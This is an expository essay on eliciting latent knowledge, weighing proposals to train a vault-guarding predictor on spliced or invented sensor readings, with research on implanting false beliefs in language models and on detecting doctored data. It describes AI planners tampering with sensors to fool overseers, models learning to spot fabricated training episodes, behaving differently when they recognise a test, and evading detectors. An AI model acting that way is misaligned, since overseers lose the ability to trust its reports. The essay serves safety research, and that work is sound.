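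Spliced examples may cause the predictor to make new calculations as well as reveal ones it was already making. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a forum post about detecting a screen in front of the vault's camera, considers a thief who knows the diamond well enough to make the sensor readings identical whether or not he steals it. A predictor might then never work out whether the diamond is gone, because it can forecast the readings without knowing. Similarly, a model could forecast silence from a broken microphone without working out whether anybody walked past, but it has to work this out when the target is a spliced recording. This helps the operators, but a good forecast would not prove that the model had this knowledge before the spliced training began.

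### Tampering that nobody has staged

The examples define what the operators mean only for the kinds of tampering they include. Christiano and colleagues found a similar limit when they considered having a trusted person tamper with the vault and label what happened. They imagined a camera whose software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator exploits one of them, while somebody watching thinks of three others, sees no sign of those, and concludes that nothing is wrong.

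Training on the operator's labels would penalize a reporter that copied this observer's mistake. It would not penalize a reporter that checked for all hundred weaknesses, because that reporter would do as well as the direct translator on everything a person could stage. The two would give different answers when the AI used an attack that people don't understand. The example in ARC's report is a fact about transistors that lets the AI corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to a person.

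Training on spliced recordings can also fail to distinguish between two rules. Consider a third rule, "predict an intact device if the tampering is of a kind people know about, and otherwise predict what the real device will record." In every staged episode, it gives footsteps a probability of 0.99, as the intact-device rule does. The difference in loss is therefore ln(0.99 / 0.99) = 0, and adding a million episodes wouldn't change it. Staging a wider range of attacks would eliminate cruder rules, such as one that covers only severed cables, but it wouldn't eliminate this one, because people can't stage an attack they don't know about.

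A model would therefore learn whichever of these rules training favored in the absence of evidence. The intact-device rule looks simpler, since it doesn't have to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar tampering. But a predictor already needs to forecast what damaged devices record, and training might more easily add a set of exceptions to that ability than build a separate one for intact devices. No experiment on spliced sensor data has shown which is more likely.

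Even a model that learned the intact-device rule perfectly could give a misleading answer, because a thief can deceive a sensor without touching it. A commenter on *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* describes two identical ceiling cameras, only one of which the AI has a reason to fool. If the AI puts up a screen far from both, the second camera films the screen too. Neither camera is damaged, and the operators asked the model to predict what a brand-new one in the same place would show, which is the same false picture.

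The operators could try splicing here too. They could film a room with a screen in it, take the screen down, film the room again, and use the second film as the target. The forecast would then describe what an undisturbed device would record in undisturbed surroundings, so the operators would have to decide what counts as a disturbance. A screen showing a false picture presumably does, but it is less clear whether a curtain drawn for privacy or a display case that reflects the room should count.

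Asking about several kinds of sensor would help catch cruder tricks. A screen that fools a camera doesn't hide a thief's footsteps from a microphone or put the diamond's weight back on a pressure plate. Another commenter on the post makes a similar point about sensors the AI has not been trying to fool, which are most useful when faking them takes separate work. But a counterfeit diamond of the right weight would still get past the camera, the microphone and the pressure plate.

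Research on sensor faults suggests that training on one kind of failure may help with another. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Brandt in which a model trained on simulated sensor faults, and what it learned carried over to types of fault it hadn't seen. The paper's own benchmark covers virtual sensors, which are models that estimate something hard to measure from other devices' readings. It tests six kinds of model on nine datasets, with ten types of failure.

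Each of the six models did worse than guessing the average on at least one combination of failure and severity. Brandt and colleagues tried three methods of making one of the models more robust, including training it on simulated faults. Each method made it as robust as the most robust models, but less accurate when the sensors were working properly.

The benchmark's sensor failures include constant offsets, gradual drifts, random spikes and readings that stick at one value. These differ enough to make the carry-over encouraging, but all are simple distortions of a signal. The benchmark also applies them to one sensor at a time while the others stay accurate, whereas an AI trying to make the vault look safe could choose which sensors to attack and keep their readings consistent with one another.

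## Can readings be written for a sensor nobody could build?

A camera, a microphone and a pressure plate can't distinguish a counterfeit diamond of the right weight from a real one, but a jeweler's tester might. The tester would also fail to detect Christiano's army of tiny machines, an example from the Alignment Research Center's post on counterexamples, because the machines could respond to the probe as a real diamond would.

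We can write the extreme case down. Let W be a vault that still holds the diamond and W′ one where the machines have replaced it. Suppose that

s(W) = s(W′) for every sensor s that anybody can build.

Any conclusion people draw from those sensors is then the same for both vaults, however many sensors they install. But the predictor also receives the planned actions, and a plan that builds the machines differs from one that doesn't. If people trained it to forecast a sensor whose readings differ between W and W′, it could therefore give different forecasts for the two. People would have to write that sensor's readings themselves, because nobody can build it to record them.

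### Maxwell's three examples

Maxwell described three ways to write readings for a sensor nobody could build. In each, the operators give the model a written description of an imaginary device, stage an event in the vault and type in the readings.

One example is a "telepathic sensor" that supposedly hangs above the vault's camera. A person walks up to three boxes, X, Y and Z, visibly ponders, and opens box Y. The operators go back to a moment in the film when the person is still thinking and hasn't moved, and enter the reading "The person intends to open box Y" for that moment.

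The operators know which box the person chose because the rest of the film shows the person opening it. The model shouldn't get that part as input, or it could look up the answer. If its film stops while the person is still pondering, the model has to work out the choice from earlier clues, such as a glance at one of the boxes. The operators still have to guess when the person decided, because the film doesn't show that.

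In episodes like this, the person always opens the box named in the reading, so a forecast of which box will open next fits the readings as well as a forecast of what the person intends. The two forecasts differ when somebody changes their mind or finds the box locked. The operators could stage such cases, and know the intention, by giving an actor secret instructions and calling the actor away before any box is open. What the model learned would still have to carry over to people whose intentions the operators can't know this way, such as a burglar who hides what he wants.

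Maxwell's "x-ray vision" sensor can point in different directions. A person shuffles a deck of cards under a table, shows the nine of hearts to the camera, and puts it face down on top of the deck. In the typed readings, the sensor points away until the person finishes, then turns to the table and registers that the top card is the nine of hearts.

Here the operators know the card because the camera saw it, but the model gets the same film. To predict the reading, the model has to remember the card and track where it went. That is useful practice for a vault where somebody might cover the diamond. Anyone can check the answer by turning over the card. The skill would have to carry over to objects that no camera ever saw.

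The operators could try to train for this by cutting the moment when the person shows the card, but this helps only if other evidence remains, such as a reflection of the card in a window. Without such evidence, the best possible forecast after a fair shuffle would give each of the 52 cards a probability of 1/52, and the model would learn only to guess. Describing a better sensor doesn't give the model information it can't infer.

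The remaining example is a sensor that beeps whenever a nanobot, a microscopic robot, is within ten feet. The operators run a sequence of actions that builds nanobots and moves them near the sensor's supposed position. Because they chose the actions, they know when the nanobots arrive, and they write beeps into the data from that moment. This sensor comes closest to what Christiano's case requires, but forecasts of its readings would have to carry over from machines that people know how to build to machines that an AI builds by a method nobody recognizes.

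Christiano thought this example resembled having a person operate the vault and label what happened, a strategy he and his colleagues had already judged insufficient. It also requires operators who can build nanobots. They could use a simulated vault or larger robots instead, but then the model would have to generalize from those substitutes as well.

### A sensor for the model's own knowledge

Maxwell's original post contains a more extreme device, a "diamond presence sensor," which would be described as measuring the probability that the AI's latent knowledge assigns to the diamond being in the vault. He wondered whether using this device was cheating and only moved the problem. The idea was recent, and he wanted to think about it more before relying on it.

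To write readings for the nanobot sensor, the operators need to know what is in the room, but for the diamond presence sensor they need to know what the model has worked out. If the diamond is in plain view, they can safely write a number close to 1. If an operator pockets the diamond while every sensor is off, leaving no evidence for the model, the correct reading is still close to 1, because that is the probability the model would assign to the diamond being there. In less clear-cut cases, the operators would have to guess what the model knows, which is what they wanted to learn from the sensor.

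A simpler device avoids that difficulty. It reads 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't, and the operators score the forecasts with the logarithmic loss used earlier for the footsteps. If the model's evidence supports a probability q that the diamond is there, and the model forecasts p, its expected loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The derivative with respect to p is zero when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), so the loss is lowest at p = q. Training on the simple detector therefore already rewards the model for giving the probability its evidence supports, and the operators need to know only about the diamond.

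The people who write the readings still have to be right about whether the diamond is there. If they write 1 after every theft that is too subtle for them to notice, the model minimizes its loss by forecasting the probability that they will write 1, whether or not the diamond is there.

Maxwell thought that aiming at truth might still be easier than aiming at what people would endorse. A model trained to seek people's endorsement might end up seeking only their approval, which they can give by mistake. He thought the match between a model's picture of the world and the world itself was probably a more natural concept, though a model might instead learn a person's mistaken idea of that match. He suggested training first on data without people or other agents, so that the model could learn a concept of truth and reuse it later. This would be hard to combine with written descriptions of sensors,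 because the model has to learn English to read them, and most English text is by and about people.

He also considered the goal of making sentient life flourish, which is harder to define than keeping a diamond safe. He said one could ask many different factual questions and combine the answers. One example was whether an all-knowing version of Gandhi, given a lot of time to think, would be pleased with how things were going. Christiano agreed that truthful answers about facts would be enough, because people could leave the hard moral questions to better-equipped people in the future. But fabricated readings seem poorly suited to the Gandhi question, because operators can't stage an episode in which they know what he would think, as they can with the location of nanobots.

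### An ideal sensor and a plain question

Christiano's general reply was that asking a model what an ideal sensor would show has much the same difficulties as asking it what is really happening. To see why, we can convert a dataset of labeled questions into a dataset of sensor readings by replacing each question with a description of a device that displays the answer, and keeping the labels the same. For example, "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" becomes "a screen that shows *yes* whenever the diamond is on the pedestal."

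As with the pinhole question, the new wording doesn't by itself favor either reporter. The human simulator now predicts what a person watching the film would expect the screen to show, and it fits the labels as well as before.

Staging can favor the direct translator if the person writing the readings knows something that a viewer of the film would miss. Describing a sensor to a pretrained model might also help by pushing it toward facts and away from opinions, because text about thermometers and scales mostly treats a reading as a fact about the thing measured. This is speculative, and the model would also have read about broken thermometers and rigged scales.

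In the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano thinks a predictor is even more likely to behave badly if it is given a description of a sensor that people obviously couldn't have built. The predictor might assign some probability to an ordinary camera being hidden behind the pedestal, but it would assign none to a telepathic sensor being above the door.

Maxwell's staged examples partly address this objection. They pair descriptions of impossible devices with sensible readings, so a model trained on them has evidence that static or silence doesn't follow such a description. But the model would also have reason to conclude that a person wrote the readings, and it might learn to copy that person.

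### Giving the labelers a better camera

A commenter on ARC's prize announcement proposed another way for labelers to know more than the model. The first version used two predictors. A weak one received a low-resolution film, perhaps of only part of the room, and a strong one received a sharp film of the whole room. The reporter was trained to state what the weak predictor had inferred, using labels from people who had the strong predictor's help.

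After some discussion, the commenter preferred a version with a single predictor. People watch a sharp film of the vault before the plan and a predicted sharp film of it afterward, then label what happened. The operators then blur both films and train the reporter on the blurred versions. They choose episodes in which people can label perfectly from the sharp films but the predictor can't be sure what is happening from the blurred ones.

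The reporter now has a higher loss if it copies what a person would conclude from the blurred film. But another commenter pointed out that the reporter could imitate what a person would think *with more information*. The proposer replied that a human simulator has no access to the sharp film. This answer seems incomplete, because the simulator can estimate what the sharp film probably shows, as the predictor does.

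For example, suppose the diamond is really there in 80 percent of episodes with a certain kind of blurred film, but a person watching the film would be 99 percent sure it was there.

| Reporter | Probability given in training | Average loss in nats | Probability given for a theft that fools the sharp camera too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0.80 | 0.50 | Near 0 |
| Simulator of a person with the blurred film | 0.99 | 0.93 | Near 1 |
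| Simulator of a person with the sharp film | 0.80 | 0.50 | Near 1 |

The last column assumes that the predictor has worked out the theft from the planned actions. Blurring the film rules out the simplest human simulator, but it doesn't distinguish the direct translator from a simulator of a better-informed person. These two give different answers only when a theft would fool people who have the sharp film, and those people can't label such a theft correctly.

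In the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano raises the same concern about installing extra sensors that people can see but that the AI never has to predict. A reporter could predict the readings of all the sensors and then compute what a person would infer from them. He doubts that this would take much more computation than the original human simulator. The reporter could do this without an exact list of the sensors, because it could predict readings for any that might exist and simulate showing them to the person.

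Maxwell's telepathic sensor also depends on the operators having a better view than the model. They can watch the person open the box, but the model's film ends before that. If the person opened box Y only to mislead anyone who watched the film later, the operators would write down the wrong intention.

### Seeing people through walls

Engineers have trained a model on labels from a better sensor and then used it where that sensor was useless. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals*, trained a model to find people's heads, elbows, knees and other body points from radio reflections. People can't label these reflections by eye, so the researchers attached a web camera to the radio and synchronized the two to within about seven milliseconds on average. An existing vision model, OpenPose, located 14 body points in the camera's pictures, and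 the radio model learned to match OpenPose's output from the reflections alone.

Zhao and colleagues collected more than 50 hours of data in 50 places around their campus, including offices, corridors and a cafeteria. They trained on 70 percent of the recordings with people in open view and tested on the rest, with no place appearing in both groups. None of the training data showed people behind a wall.

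To test the model on people behind walls, the researchers needed to know where those people's limbs were. They set up eight cameras with a view of the people, labeled the pictures by hand, built three-dimensional poses from them, and projected the poses onto the view of the camera beside the radio. They used these recordings only for testing.

The score was average precision, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the predicted skeletons match the real ones, averaged over ten thresholds from loose to strict. The radio model scored 62.4 in open view and 58.1 through walls. OpenPose scored 68.8 in open view and failed completely when a wall blocked the camera.

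The researchers also tested whether the skeletons preserved enough detail to identify people. They trained classifiers on the movements of 100 people walking freely, with separate data for open view and for walls. From clips of about two seconds, the classifiers identified the right person 83.4 percent of the time in open view and 84.4 percent through walls. The researchers already knew who was walking, so they could check the results without labeling anybody's limbs.

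On the loosest threshold, the radio model outperformed OpenPose, the model that had supplied its labels, by 93.3 to 77.8. Zhao and colleagues explain that OpenPose sometimes detects people in posters or window reflections, and that the radio model raises fewer false alarms. Presumably a paper poster doesn't reflect radio waves as a body does, so the radio model has little information for predicting this mistake. The SmartVault's predictor, however, receives the same film that fools the people labeling it, and can use that film to predict their mistakes.

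The results support one part of Maxwell's idea, that a model can learn from labels where people can see and still give good answers where they can't. But the radio was a real sensor whose signal reached the hidden people. The researchers could also observe the truth behind the wall by putting cameras there, whereas no camera could check a telepathic sensor's readings of a burglar's mind.

Later systems still depend on real recordings, which nobody could collect from an impossible sensor. *MIMORPHEUS* (2026), which also concerns training radar models with labels from another kind of sensor, describes successors that recover three-dimensional skeletons or combine several radar views to follow walkers at long distances. It notes that these systems still need substantial data collected for their own sensing setups, so it concentrates on training data instead of the design of the pose model.

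### A wall and an adversary

Zhao and colleagues explain their result by noting that a wall weakens a radio signal but keeps its structure, so the signal from a person behind the wall is much like the signal from a person in front of it. Their model also processes every position in the same way, so it can recognize a pattern in one part of a room after learning it in another.

In simplified form, if R is the reflection from a person in the open, the reflection from behind a wall is aR, where a is a number less than 1. The relation between the shape of the signal and the pose of the body stays the same, so what the model learned in the open still applies, even though its training data included no walls.

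A planner that tampers with sensors can change that relation. It might hide a thief behind a metal sheet, which radio waves can't get through, or move a reflector so that it looks like a guard on patrol. The radio model already fails when a metal cabinet hides somebody or when people stand too close together. Those failures were accidental, but a planner could look for them and use them.

Searching also makes rare errors matter more. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 causes the radio model to give a falsely reassuring answer. Somebody walking behind a wall at random would hardly ever cause that error, so it would barely affect a test like the one with eight cameras. But a planner that considers 100,000 plans would find about ten such plans. If each looks as good as a plan that protects the diamond, the planner has no reason to avoid them, and if real protection is difficult, they may be the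 best-looking plans it has.

The test cameras also had an advantage because nobody was trying to fool the researchers who used them. If Christiano's machines had replaced a person behind the wall with an imitation, the eight cameras would have filmed the imitation, and the researchers would have labeled it as a person.

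## What else could the model learn from the same data?

Operators who splice a recording or type in a reading want the model to learn what a working sensor would show. Training scores the model only on how well its forecasts match the targets, so it could instead learn to forecast what the people who made the dataset would put in it.

### Rules that fit the same targets

Maxwell raised this problem himself in the comment that introduced spliced recordings, where he listed "hypotheses which reference dataset doctoring" as a possible concern. The simplest of these is the fabrication hypothesis, "predict what the maker of this dataset inserted." In the broken-microphone recipe, a model using this rule could infer from the cut in the film that somebody staged the episode, and forecast footsteps because people who stage such episodes add them to the soundtrack. The forecast is right, but the reason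 for it doesn't apply when nobody has edited the data.

Maxwell also mentioned the rule "predict what the operator would want me to predict" and wasn't sure whether it would be a bad one to learn. An operator who worries about thieves, for example, wants to know about footsteps. A model following this rule gives the intended answer if it works out what the operator would want given everything the model knows, but it is a human simulator if it works out what the operator expects after watching the film. Both versions make the same forecasts in training because the operators know what happened in the episodes they stage.

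Christiano's objection, that the model might learn to predict whatever process produced the readings, covers many such rules. How much harm they do depends on the process. A spliced target comes from a working microphone during a second run of the same events. Predicting what a second run would record is close to what the operators want, unless that run would include the tampering too. A handwritten reading records what a person believes, so a model that predicts it will repeat that person's mistakes. The objection is therefore more serious for impossible sensors than for spliced recordings.

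The predictor may also represent what different observers believe. To forecast a burglary, it may need to infer what the guard has heard, because that determines whether he raises the alarm. It may also need to infer what the thief thinks the guard knows. It might even represent what a very capable AI with access to every sensor would conclude. These simulated observers are right in most staged episodes, so a model could learn to report what one of them believes. The imaginary AI would be the hardest to rule out, because it would be wrong only when a plan fooled every sensor.

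Suppose a thief walks beneath a microphone that the planner has secretly disabled, after luring the guard away. The operators suspect nothing.

| Rule | Staged walk past the broken microphone | Live theft |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast what an intact microphone would record | Footsteps | Footsteps |
| Forecast what the dataset's maker inserted, or the device's reading if nobody inserted anything | Footsteps | Silence |
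| Forecast what the operators expect to hear | Footsteps | An empty room |
| Forecast a second run with a new microphone | Footsteps | Footsteps, unless the second run repeats the tampering |
| Report what a guard in the vault hears | Footsteps | Nothing |

The last row depends on a guard standing nearby in the staged episodes. The operators could exclude that rule by staging some walks without him, but to exclude every rule like it, they would have to think of every observer the model might simulate.

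### Adding a third rule to the calculation

In the footsteps calculation, each spliced episode favored the intact-device rule over the damaged-device rule by about 4.6 nats. A third rule, the splice-spotting rule, predicts the inserted sound if the episode looks spliced and the device's output otherwise.

Suppose the model can always recognize a splice, and the operators use the same sensor description for spliced episodes and for ordinary recordings of tampering.

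| Rule | Loss per spliced episode | Loss per ordinary recording of tampering | Forecast for the live theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged device | 4.61 | 0.01 | Silence |
| Intact device | 0.01 | 4.61 | Footsteps |
| Splice-spotting | 0.01 | 0.01 | Silence |

The splice-spotting rule fits everything. In a dataset of 105 spliced episodes and 100 ordinary recordings, its total loss is about 2 nats, while the intact-device rule's is about 462. The operators can remove this disadvantage by using separate descriptions for the undamaged microphone and the real one, as before. The intended rule is then to forecast whichever device the description names, and it also has a loss of 0.01 on every episode. After n spliced episodes, its lead over the splice-spotting rule is

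n ln(0.99 / 0.99) + a = a,

where a is the lead it had before training. More episodes never change this number. If a is negative, the model learns the splice-spotting rule, and in live use, where nothing looks spliced, it forecasts the tampered reading.

A rule that makes an exception for tampering nobody knows about ties with the intended rule in the same way, and people can't stage a counterexample to it. Here the operators have more control, because they can change how an episode looks. If the model gives a probability s that a spliced episode is spliced, the splice-spotting rule gives footsteps a probability of

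0.99s + 0.01(1 − s).

At s = 0.9 this is about 0.89, and the intended rule gains 0.10 nats per episode. If it started 20 nats behind (still an invented figure), it would catch up after about 190 episodes. If spliced and ordinary episodes were equally common and looked exactly alike, s would be 0.5, the gain would be 0.68 nats, and 30 episodes would be enough. But at s = 0.99 it would take about 2,000, so small traces of editing can make catching up take much longer.

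A trace can help the model only if it appears in the input. The model can't use a mismatch between the film and the target to make its forecast, because it doesn't have the target yet. This favors Maxwell's twin-microphone recipe, in which the film can come from a single unedited run. But a predictor that uses earlier sensor readings as input could detect a click where the operators joined two pieces of sound.

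The model can also learn to recognize a splice from the description. If the words "an undamaged microphone" appear only in spliced episodes, they mark an episode as fabricated, however good the editing is. The operators could avoid this by using the same words with ordinary recordings from microphones that really are undamaged.

### Which rule do language models learn?

Nobody knows which of these rules training would favor in a sensor predictor. The nearest evidence comes from language models. In *synthetic document finetuning*, which Anthropic researchers described in an April 2025 blog post, one language model writes many articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true. The researchers then train another model on these documents as if they were ordinary text.

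The model could fit this data perfectly by learning a rule much like splice-spotting, which is to predict the false claim in documents like these and give the true answer elsewhere. Asking the trained model about the claim in an ordinary conversation shows whether it learned that rule.

For most false claims, a model seems to learn more than how to repeat the claim. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. The training data for each claim was 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained models were then given tasks that depended on the claim without stating it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They generally used the false claims in these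 tasks. They mostly kept to the claims even when told that they had just been trained on something false, or when a second model argued against the claims for four turns.

The false answers typically began to appear after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For one implausible claim, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, with the same amount of training, reduced the rate of false answers to open-ended questions from 80 to 50 percent. For more plausible claims, the researchers could use substantially fewer different documents without weakening the effect.

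Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. This behavior is closer to the splice-spotting rule, because the model gives the fabricated answer in one setting and the true one in another. A spliced episode in which a smashed microphone keeps recording footsteps also contradicts basic knowledge. An episode that describes an undamaged microphone avoids this contradiction, which is another reason to use separate descriptions.

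In these experiments, "belief" mostly refers to behavior. In *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a researcher who replicated some of the earlier Anthropic results argues that language models have "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. He considers measurement the core problem in this area. A model might give the implanted answer on every test the researchers thought of and a different answer elsewhere.

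### Recognizing a fabrication and learning from it

A model that can tell a document is fake may still learn from it as if it were genuine. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model how artificial 40 of the training documents looked. It rated the documents for most claims as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its answers. They also put a sentence at the top of each document saying it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. This weakened the effect of training only for the implausible claims.

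In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that told a false story, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics, and repeatedly warned that it was false. Some warnings applied to a whole document and others to individual sentences. After training, a large Qwen model answered as if such stories were true 88.6 percent of the time on average, up from 2.5 percent. The same models recognized the claims as false when given the documents in a prompt. A news article about the work, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, gives a rate of 92.4 percent after training on documents without the warnings, so the warnings lowered the rate by less than four percentage points.

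These results are mildly encouraging for Maxwell's proposal. They suggest that a model could be able to spot a splice even if training doesn't use that ability. But they also mean that operators can't fix an incorrect reading by adding a note that they were unsure about it.

Slocum and colleagues stopped false claims from taking hold by training a model on conversations that began with an instruction calling the facts false and telling the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model stopped giving the false answers. They think the training affected only the part of the model that role-plays. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents instead of conversations weakened the implanted claims but did not prevent them.

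This could be a problem for impossible sensors. A description of a telepathic device above the door also invites make-believe, so a model might learn to play the part of the device without connecting its readings to what it has worked out about the vault. The comparison isn't exact, because the pretending model already had a true answer that conflicted with the pretend one, whereas operators try to write true readings. Still, a predictor could use one method to forecast readings from imaginary devices and another for real ones.

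A model can also learn to switch between two ways of answering depending on a marker in its input. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted one model that would accept any claim placed inside a special tag, so that researchers wouldn't need to train a new model for every claim. They trained Qwen3-8B, which is much smaller than the Llama model above, on synthetic documents about many claims. Each document came after a tag containing the claim it supported.

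The researchers then put new claims in the tag and asked simple questions about them. The original model relied on the claim without mentioning the tag in 9% of answers, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model relied on claims in more than 9% of its answers overall, but it almost always mentioned the tag when it did. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made the task easier. The trained models were also more likely to abandon a new claim when challenged than models trained specifically on that claim.

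In a further test that is more relevant to splice-spotting, Sutradhar and Roger compared three learning rates, a routine setting that controls how much each training step changes the model. At all three, the model came to accept a false claim when it was in the tag. At the lowest rate, its answers without the tag did not change, but at the two higher rates it began to give the false answer without the tag as well. The learning rate thus helped determine whether the model learned to treat the tag as a switch or changed more generally. A trace of editing could act as a switch in a sensor predictor, and the operators might not know it was there.

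If the model learns no switch, it might conclude from a splice that smashed microphones record footsteps, which would spoil its forecasts for the vault's real devices. In some experiments, training on false text has done damage beyond the false claim itself. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a 3-billion-parameter model that changed its answers about related facts in the expected direction, but also changed its responses to control questions whose answers should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model mostly kept its control answers, but didn't always change its answers about related facts to match the false one.

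Sutradhar and Roger also measured how well models distinguished 24 real things from 24 fictional ones, including well-known fictions and names the researchers invented. Training on many documents about one false claim harmed this ability. Their tagged training preserved most of it, perhaps because the tag marked when the model should use the false claim. Their training data also included true claims with the tag and ordinary questions without it. Operators could similarly train the predictor on many ordinary recordings alongside the fabricated ones.

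All these experiments used language models and text. Their goal was to make a model replace a true answer with a false one, whereas Maxwell wanted to use fabricated data to reveal facts the model had already inferred. A model could learn fabricated readings easily and still not use its latent knowledge to predict new ones.

### Maxwell's countermeasures

Maxwell suggested several ways to stop a model from learning rules about doctored data. He presented them as quick ideas, without working out the details.

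**Removing knowledge of doctoring.** Operators could try to remove the concept of a doctored dataset from the model before training it on splices. This requires deleting one idea without damaging others, the same difficulty that Christiano raised about removing knowledge of microphones. In the vault example, a thief who plays a film in front of the camera is also doctoring its footage, so removing the idea of faked recordings could make the predictor worse at representing the tampering that the operators are trying to find.

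A model may not need to know about editing to learn the splice-spotting rule, because it can learn directly that a jump in the picture goes with footsteps in the target. To prevent this, the operators would have to remove the jump as well as the knowledge of editing.

Slocum and colleagues gave models information about synthetic document finetuning instead of removing it. They trained one model on 40,000 paraphrases of the blog post describing the technique before implanting false claims. In a separate test, they put the post in the prompt of models they had already trained. Neither step weakened the models' belief in the false claims. Knowing about the technique evidently didn't protect these models, so removing that knowledge might have made little difference to what they learned. More capable models might make better use of the knowledge.

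Maxwell's next idea was to train a classifier to distinguish doctored episodes from real ones, then improve the doctored ones until the classifier can't easily separate them. In the calculation above, this would lower s toward 0.5 and give the intended rule an advantage in every spliced episode.

Checking for traces of fabrication with a classifier works only if the classifier is at least as good at spotting them as the predictor. A classifier that examines one second of film at a time can't detect that the shadows on the wall jump forward by ten minutes. A change that makes fabricated data more convincing to one model can also make it less convincing to another. When Slocum and colleagues had a language model revise their documents to remove obvious signs of fabrication, the original Llama model's ratings hardly changed, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet rated the revised documents as more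 likely to be synthetic.

The synthetic documents also unintentionally used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text did. Asking a model trained on them whether it had any surprising beliefs was often enough to make it reveal the implanted claim. Spliced recordings could contain similar accidental patterns, such as a second run that always sounds a little emptier because the staff have left the room.

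A better classifier can use the predictor's internal activations. In another experiment, the same researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller Llama model and collected 20 more claims that they had not implanted. They trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to separate true claims from false ones, each time testing on a subject left out of the training. The classifiers identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers note that a detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief, since it might come from a quirk of the documents. Such a quirk would still be enough for the model to spot splices.

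Some differences don't come from editing. In the missing-microphone recipe, the description mentions a microphone but the film shows a bare wall. Any classifier could tell a telepathic sensor from standard equipment. Staged episodes may also differ from live ones because people staged them. A planner might produce a plan with thousands of strange movements, while every training episode shows an arm cutting a cable or breaking a microphone. A classifier that compares spliced and unspliced *staged* episodes would miss this difference, but a predictor could still use it to predict that nobody had inserted anything into the live data.

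Safety testers already have to consider that a model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. Sutradhar and Roger cite a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues titled "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated." Sutradhar and Roger tried using their tag to influence whether models treated a scenario as a test, but in initial experiments it did not work clearly better than putting the same text in an ordinary prompt. This work concerns language models in written scenarios, and nobody appears to have measured how well a predictor can distinguish staged sensor recordings from live ones.

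If the model forecasts an intact microphone only when it detects a splice, the operators could make all the live data look spliced. Maxwell suggested adding distortions to the live data, or finding another way to make the system behave in use as it does with a doctored dataset. The tag experiments make it plausible that a marker can trigger a way of answering that a model learned in training. But the operators would have to know which marker their model responds to and be able to copy it. Adding a click to the sound won't help if the model relies on a jump in the shadows.

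Even with the right marker, a model following the splice-spotting rule would try to predict the inserted sound, but nobody has inserted anything into the live episode, so it has to guess what the operators would have inserted. If it has learned that they always use a recording from a fresh microphone, it may forecast the thief's footsteps, but if it has learned that they insert whatever they believe happened, it will forecast an empty room after a theft they know nothing about. The distortions could also hide faint evidence, such as the slight movement of a shadow, that the model needs to work out what happened.

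The operators could instead make the traces uninformative during training by adding cuts and clicks at random to both ordinary and spliced recordings, much as they mount cameras at random positions. This would work for traces they know about, and they wouldn't have to distort the live data unless it stood out for having no cuts.

**Detecting reasoning about doctoring.** Finally, Maxwell suggested giving the model some problems that it can solve only by thinking about doctored data, such as identifying which of two films of the same room somebody had edited. The operators would record its internal activity on those problems and train a classifier to recognize similar activity elsewhere. If the classifier responded while the model was forecasting a live plan, they would have reason to distrust the forecast.

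The classifier works only if the model represents doctoring in a similar way when it solves the practice problems and when it forecasts sensor readings. The classifier must also distinguish a thief doctoring the camera's feed from an operator doctoring the training file. Both involve fake footage, but the operators want to know about the thief's. They could add practice problems in which a thief fakes the footage and the file itself is genuine, and train the classifier to ignore those. A rule for spotting splices might still escape detection if it is only a learned link between a click and footsteps, because it would involve no reasoning about doctoring.

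Sutradhar and Roger built a comparable tool for a simpler concept, falsehood. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words it is disposed to produce, and counted how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. When they put a false claim in the tag, such words appeared well above the usual level in the original model and hardly at all in the one they had trained. They take this as a sign that the trained model was not treating the claim as false internally, although a model could presumably represent falsehood in a form the lens doesn't translate into those words.

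Operators could also penalize the predictor whenever their detector responded, but the predictor could then keep the splice-spotting rule and compute it in a way that the detector misses. The same researchers faced a similar problem when they added a training stage that rewarded the model for using a claim without mentioning the tag. The model mentioned the tag less often, including on tests that differed from the training questions. But the researchers acknowledge that it may only have learned to leave the tag out of its answers, without accepting the claim any more than before.

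## Could any dataset be enough?

Each of Maxwell's countermeasures eliminates some wrong rules but leaves others that fit the fabricated data just as well. Christiano and colleagues had already found the same problem with three other ways of building a training set. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem about when better training data can't remove it.

### The builder and the breaker

In ARC's game, the breaker needs only one possible world in which the builder's training method might fail, but has to describe how the predictor works internally and how people label the data. The builder names the good reporter that training should find in that world, and the breaker names a bad one that training could find instead. The builder can then ask for details and try to show that the breaker's description contradicts itself or that training would prefer the good reporter. If the builder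 can't show either, the builder needs a new method.

In most of these worlds the predictor is a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which ones depend on which. One variable might be the voltage on a wire and another whether the diamond is in the room. People also have a net, with different variables. Real models are surely messier, but Christiano and colleagues think it would be odd if an honest reporter worked with a messier predictor but failed with a Bayes net.

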